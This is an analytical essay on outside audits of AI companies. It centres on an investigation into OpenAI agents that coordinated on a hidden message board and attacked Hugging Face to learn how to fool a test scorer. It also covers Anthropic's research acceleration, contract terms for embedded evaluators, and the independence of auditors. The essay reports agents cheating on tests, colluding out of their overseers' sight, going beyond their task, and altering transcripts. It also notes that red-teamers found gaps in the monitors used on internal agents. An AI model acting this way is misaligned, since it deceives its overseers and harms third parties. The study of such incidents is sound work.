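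OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind.

The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two because the first set of data was not good enough. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a reasonable way to find the attackers but tends to miss agents that only talked to them. The investigators noted the gap in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

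To test whether the larger set was complete, they then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much higher figure, because by the 3/n rule up to 3 per cent could be unaccounted for even if they had found every transcript. Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

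The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves in six days, because most ran to many millions of tokens. Even at an average of 3 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript and roughly a hundred working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out passages for them to check. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

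The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They often accepted the reasoning in a transcript too readily. As a result, one summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Sol had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misreported some of what it read.

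METR openly acknowledges these problems, and it had no realistic alternative in the time available. An auditor in the same position could measure the error rate by mixing in transcripts that people have already read closely, just as known bad entries are used to test reviewers of training data. If the company permits it, the auditor could also have a different developer's model read a sample.

Despite the gaps, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and began to organise their work.

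The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honest. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had not set it up to do so. Their reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

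The investigators could not have learned these motives by testing the main model afterwards, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that research model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts were therefore the best evidence left.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and learned facts that were not in the data. Several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some cases, which might explain why they did so here. The investigators couldn't follow up either point because both fell outside the agreed questions.

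### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of the agreement. The two documents overlap less than one might expect:

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards | 8 May to the response after the attack |
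| Main subject | What the agents did, and their reasoning | How the agents got out, what staff noticed, and what OpenAI plans to change |
| Evidence | Transcripts, messages and conversations with researchers | An internal investigation, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike |
| Left out | How the behaviour arose in training; the safeguards; OpenAI's response | The exact instructions to the agents |

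The two accounts also emphasize different motives. In its introduction, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tests. In METR's more worrying account, many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and were trying to fool the scorer. This matters for preventing a repeat, because giving agents solvable tasks would remove one of the main pressures to cheat.

OpenAI's report has the more revealing account of the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an intruder had taken control of the software store that the agents used. They took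 the store offline and made some repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about a message board before the attack. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about it or understand its significance. An auditor who asked in early July for a list of serious incidents might have received one without the alert of 27 June, because nobody had treated it as serious. The auditor would have learned much more from the closed alerts and from talking to whoever was on call that night.

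OpenAI also took a long time to find out what had happened. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

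OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures, and an embarrassing admission is usually more believable than a flattering claim. But no outsider, apart from advisers OpenAI engaged, has confirmed that the list of missed signals is complete.

Forlini points out that the outside investigation focused narrowly on the days of the attack, and that only the company described what led up to it and what followed. According to METR, the investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

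METR nevertheless calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It argues that companies should bring in independent researchers early, and OpenAI did so during its own investigation. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, supplied more data when the investigators found gaps, and raised the limit on their use of Sol from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Without this access, the public would have had only the company's account of why the agents acted as they did.

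Both the praise and the criticism seem justified. The investigators had very good evidence for the questions they could ask, but OpenAI reserved for itself the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and why people who noticed it did not stop it. In any later investigation, outside investigators should at least be able to add questions when the evidence points beyond the agreed scope, as the interviews did here.

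### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help to build better models may improve them faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

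The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. It also saw figures on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it saw surveys of employees as well. During the assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was getting access like an employee's. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

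METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The answer depends a good deal on how one does the calculation:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
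|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

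The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because once a model gets nearly every question right, further improvement no longer shows up in its score. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its August assessment partly for this reason. Better scores on tasks with clear answers also don't necessarily mean equal progress on messier work.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the public models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that this argument no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result but notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. That makes the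 finding a little more persuasive, because the team is less likely to have read its own opinion into uncertain evidence.

METR also had to work out why progress was faster. Internal records allowed it to rule out some explanations, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, this guess implies that it would be about 1.2 without AI. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the benchmark estimate because nobody can observe how the same company would have done without AI, so METR had to rely on judgement and on what employees said.

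METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

The public can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing it would probably not have settled the matter, but other experts could have weighed it differently.

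Anthropic's reason is serious. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, a report that helps competitors catch up could add to it. But readers must then take the central estimate largely on trust. METR's judgement deserves some trust, particularly since it gave a wide range and listed ways it could be wrong in either direction. Still, having a second independent group examine the same evidence would be more useful than further assurances from METR.

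Even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica, so it depended on scores that the company supplied. Rerunning a few benchmarks on an unreleased model would have helped check the data points that contributed most to the result.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation is not evidence of a bad result. But outsiders cannot estimate this split, and a company has reasons to keep it quiet. METR did disclose that the check had been planned. Before starting, an auditor should get written agreement on the list of checks and on the right to name publicly any that the company withdraws.

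### Which findings needed inside access

Most of the important results would have been out of reach for someone with only a customer account, but the evidence that made the difference was not always access to a model:

| Finding | Inside evidence | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer | Transcripts with raw reasoning, and the agents' messages | Hugging Face's own report, with technical evidence of the break-in |
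| Internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Unreleased models, and facts about how four companies monitored them | Public models and system cards |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Scores of public models, which could also fit a single jump |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Records of training compute | Outside estimates |
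| AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration | Interviews, data on AI use and evidence that Anthropic redacted | Very little |
| OpenAI staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June | Incident records, outside METR's seven questions | OpenAI's own account |

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from ordinary business records. METR could reject one explanation for Anthropic's acceleration by looking at how much computing power the company had used, and anyone investigating OpenAI's missed warnings would start with its alerts. Companies could share such records with an auditor without giving access to the model weights.

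An auditor cannot test a company's defences from records alone, because a monitoring log contains only what the monitor detected. METR has therefore run red-team exercises against the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the monitoring in place up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Verifying the patches would require repeating the attacks, so the auditor should arrange a return visit before the first one ends.

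## Reporting the findings and keeping the auditor independent

An auditor who has spent weeks inside a company knows things that readers of the report can't check. To decide how far to trust the conclusion, readers need to know what the audit covered, what the company withheld and what power it had over the auditor. In 2026 the leading companies gave up some of their control over what outsiders publish, but they still choose those outsiders and can end the arrangement.

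### What a report has to contain

The auditor of the invented chatbot might publish something like this, assuming that the testers got no usable answers:

| Part of the report | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The public app on 1 December 2026, with model version 4.2 and that day's system prompt and filter. Business customers' access and internal models were outside the audit |
| Access given | Test accounts, the filter settings, and the records behind the company's own test |
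| Access refused | The list of models that staff use internally |
| Methods | 300 requests written by chemists; trained testers spent up to an hour on each; marking guide attached |
| Findings | No usable answers. The company's records do not support its published failure rate of 0.5 per cent |
| Confidence | 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 for requests of this kind. An audit at this level (AAL-1) would probably miss deliberate concealment |
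| When the finding lapses | On any change to the weights, and in any case on 1 June 2027. A new prompt or filter suspends it until the auditor has rerun a sample |
| Redactions | The company removed two paragraphs about how the filter works. Neither affects the conclusion |

When a company refuses an auditor access, the auditor may be tempted to leave this out of the report to avoid annoying the company. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce promises that when it reports on OpenAI's alignment tests, it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum.

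A good report also includes enough evidence for other experts to disagree with it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, so detail helps them copy what works. Outside scientists, who gain much less than a company's employees from faster AI development, can join the debate about standards. Readers can also tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, admits that the Hugging Face investigation fell short because the investigators described their methods but didn't publish their prompts or code.

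Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and what companies say about it is too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, outsiders should investigate open questions as scientists do. That seems right for loss of control but less persuasive for narrow claims like the chatbot's failure rate, which an auditor can test.

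Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability, such as a universal jailbreak, is clearly undesirable, could soon help someone do harm, and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce warns the developer about these before publishing, as is customary in cybersecurity. It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws.

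Companies would like advance notice of findings in general. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Delaying publication protects the public while a jailbreak is being fixed, but delaying a report that a company broke its own safety policy mainly protects the company. The auditor should therefore agree on a maximum delay beforehand and limit it to findings that someone could exploit.

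### Redactions, and how METR discloses them

METR puts a short notice near the top of its reports, which it calls a redaction summary statement. In it, METR explains what power the company had over the text, whether the company used that power, and whether the conclusions depend on anything the company removed. Three recent statements describe very different situations:

- Jurkovic and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but had removed nothing.
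- In the Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text said so.
- In November 2026, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Marking redactions in an audit report works only if the auditor's contract protects the practice. Otherwise, a company could ask the auditor to rewrite a paragraph, and readers would never know that anything had been removed. A company bound by such a contract can still keep information secret, but it has to let readers know, which gives it a reason to redact less.

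The statement depends on the auditor's judgement of what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only redactions that it considered highly relevant, and companies removed several interesting supporting details without notice in the text. Readers also don't learn whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying. Suppose an auditor has six reassuring pieces of evidence and four worrying ones, and the company redacts three of the worrying ones because they contain trade secrets. Each redaction may be legitimate, but readers now see six reassuring pieces and one worrying one. The auditor could correct this impression by publishing the original counts, if the contract allows it.

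Reviewers can also check what a company has removed from its own risk report, as METR did with Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic had already shared redacted and unredacted drafts with the reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to work under much tighter control. OpenAI's contracts with them, excerpts of which it published in November 2025, required written approval before testers published anything. The contracts made the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers who thought the terms unfair could not disclose them publicly. Anthropic's veto over the October 2026 review also came from an older agreement, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

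The newer arrangements embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic announced one with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

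| | Veto | Redaction | Delay | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | None | Certain sensitive information; METR can disclose the effect on its findings | METR published its November assessment a week after finishing the work | No money; free tokens, equipment and workspace | Ongoing; six staff |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | None | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Four months; six staff |
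| OpenAI with METR | None | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | No money, under METR's general policy | First phase covers one large training run |
| OpenAI with Transluce | None for released models; no publication of results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can disclose the effect | OpenAI can request one | No money; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Six weeks from early December |
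| OpenAI with Goodfire | None | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one | Goodfire is a commercial firm | Goodfire publishes as the work progresses |

The most worrying term is the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could report it to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not publish it. The committee is a useful safeguard because it will receive the full findings and can compare them with the public report. But the people most exposed to a dangerous internal model may work at another company, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

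Apollo Research has accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so. The rule stops an engineer's mistaken remark from being published as fact. It could also keep out true remarks that no record confirms, and staff may speak less freely if they expect the company to review what they said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

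OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. That conclusion is fair given the terms so far, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

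Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat Goodfire's publications as those of a supplier to OpenAI.

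### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on it to be a check at all.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside. METR replies in general terms that it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from going easy on a friend. METR could do more by keeping people with close personal ties off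 an assessment and having an outside firm check that it does so. Gyges proposes something similar.

The financial case against METR is weaker. METR is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. It accepts free tokens, which Gyges points out are the companies' main product and worth millions of dollars. But METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The tokens for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, or 0.6 per cent of that. METR could probably pay for many of its tokens, and doing so would remove the objection.

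Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders invest in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up but admits to having no proof. The funding trail is thin evidence of influence, though it does show a gap in METR's rule, which covers companies' employees but not their investors.

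Staff numbers matter more for some tasks than for others. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A very small team was enough to study how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but the banking comparison suggests that six people could not watch everything the company does.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. A reader commenting on METR's Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR wrote in the report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A careful author might cut such a claim anyway, but METR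 also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

METR's published conclusions seem independent of the companies it evaluates. When Anthropic said publicly that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold, METR replied that they plausibly had. But this one published disagreement doesn't show how many weaker criticisms METR dropped.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how models can deceive their testers. It also says they should be independent, and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are hard to meet together, because most people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies or know people who do. An accounting firm would have stricter rules on conflicts of interest but know much less about the subject. Gyges is probably right that METR is nothing like a bank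 regulator, but its work still has some value, because the public would otherwise have had only Anthropic's account of the threshold.

### Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. About half continued as before. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

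1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them were auditing plants under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the difference.

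Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If plants' emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on serious offenders, including closing a plant.

The trial strongly suggests that auditors distort their findings when the audited company hires and pays them. It can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. This matters for AI audits because METR and Transluce already refuse money from the companies they audit, but those companies still choose them, and nobody routinely repeats their work.

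Some parts of the remedy would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same standard measurement, while only a few groups in the world can assess a frontier model. An engineer can also measure a chimney again, but there is no agreed instrument for detecting whether a model has hidden aims. And most countries have no regulator ready to act on the results.

Rechecking carries over best. Suppose an auditor's report contains 15 checkable findings, three of which are false, and a second team repeats 20 per cent of them, chosen at random. The chance that its three checks include at least one false finding is:

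1 − (12/15 × 11/14 × 10/13) ≈ 52 per cent

An auditor who expects a 50% chance of being exposed has a strong reason to be careful. The second team needs the same access as the first, so the company would have to agree to provide it before the audit starts.

### What companies did after a public audit

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs rarely misclassified light-skinned men but often misclassified darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on new versions of the products and added two more companies.

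| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates fell sharply. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had much higher error rates than those three in the second audit. This is good evidence that publicity helped, although the researchers had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so those two may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use, so they could have tuned their products to that set without improving as much on other faces. A fresh set of photographs would have helped to rule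 this out.

Unlike many audits, the study gave a simple number for each named product, so customers could compare them, and it concerned a technical fault that the companies could fix. New York's hiring law also produces simple numbers, but employers post them on their own websites and few people compare them. METR avoided comparing companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and so gave up much of the pressure that seems to have worked on Microsoft and IBM.

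### Proposed remedies

Accreditation would require auditors to show they are competent and free of serious conflicts of interest before they can sell audits. California's planned registry of AI auditors is a step in this direction, and Illinois will need something similar by 2028 for its mandatory audits to be meaningful. But it is hard to decide what to examine candidates on. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A licensing body that sets detailed rules too early could require methods that don't work and exclude the small research groups developing better ones.

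The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, already sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. These requirements cover matters such as competence and impartiality. The certificate concerns a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The certifier checks whether the company has a process for handling risks, not how often the model fails, so a company could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent. The company still chooses and pays its certifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

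An "auditor of auditors" would inspect auditors' work after the fact. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal, does this for American financial audits by reviewing a sample of firms' audits each year. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates the problem, but it shows that even a mature, licensed profession can produce a lot of poor work. For AI, such a body would need the power to see what companies had redacted so that it could judge whether a redaction summary statement was accurate, which no reader can do now.

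Pooled payment would copy Gujarat more directly. Developers would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and a public body would use it to hire auditors. An auditor's next contract would then no longer depend on a favourable report. This would not help if companies could still refuse a particular auditor, since an auditor could lose access by being unpopular with them. A law could allow refusal only for a stated reason, such as a security risk, and let the public body decide whether the reason is good enough. With so few qualified groups, the body would probably have to rotate auditors rather than draw them by lot.

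Legal protection would help researchers who have no relationship with the company. Testing a public chatbot for dangerous answers often breaks its terms of use, so a researcher risks losing the account or being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but the policy doesn't bind companies, and research on bias may not count as security research. A promise from companies would place little burden on them and would have made work like Gender Shades safer to do, but it wouldn't let outsiders test the internal models that worry METR most.

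Many who argue for these rules would profit from them. Mandatory audits create customers for auditors, and accreditation keeps out competitors. The British Standards Institution promotes ISO/IEC 42006 and also sells certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier AI, or at least $400 million a year combined. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, so this would pay for 400 audits a year, far more than the number of frontier developers. Accenture presumably expects a much larger market. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on a leading model could hurt its other work.

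Non-profit evaluators want funding and influence too. Still, it matters which rules an audit firm supports. Compulsory audits and licences bring it more business, while random assignment, a fixed fee and a second team rechecking its work would make its income less certain and its mistakes easier to find. The Gujarat trial tested those last three rules.
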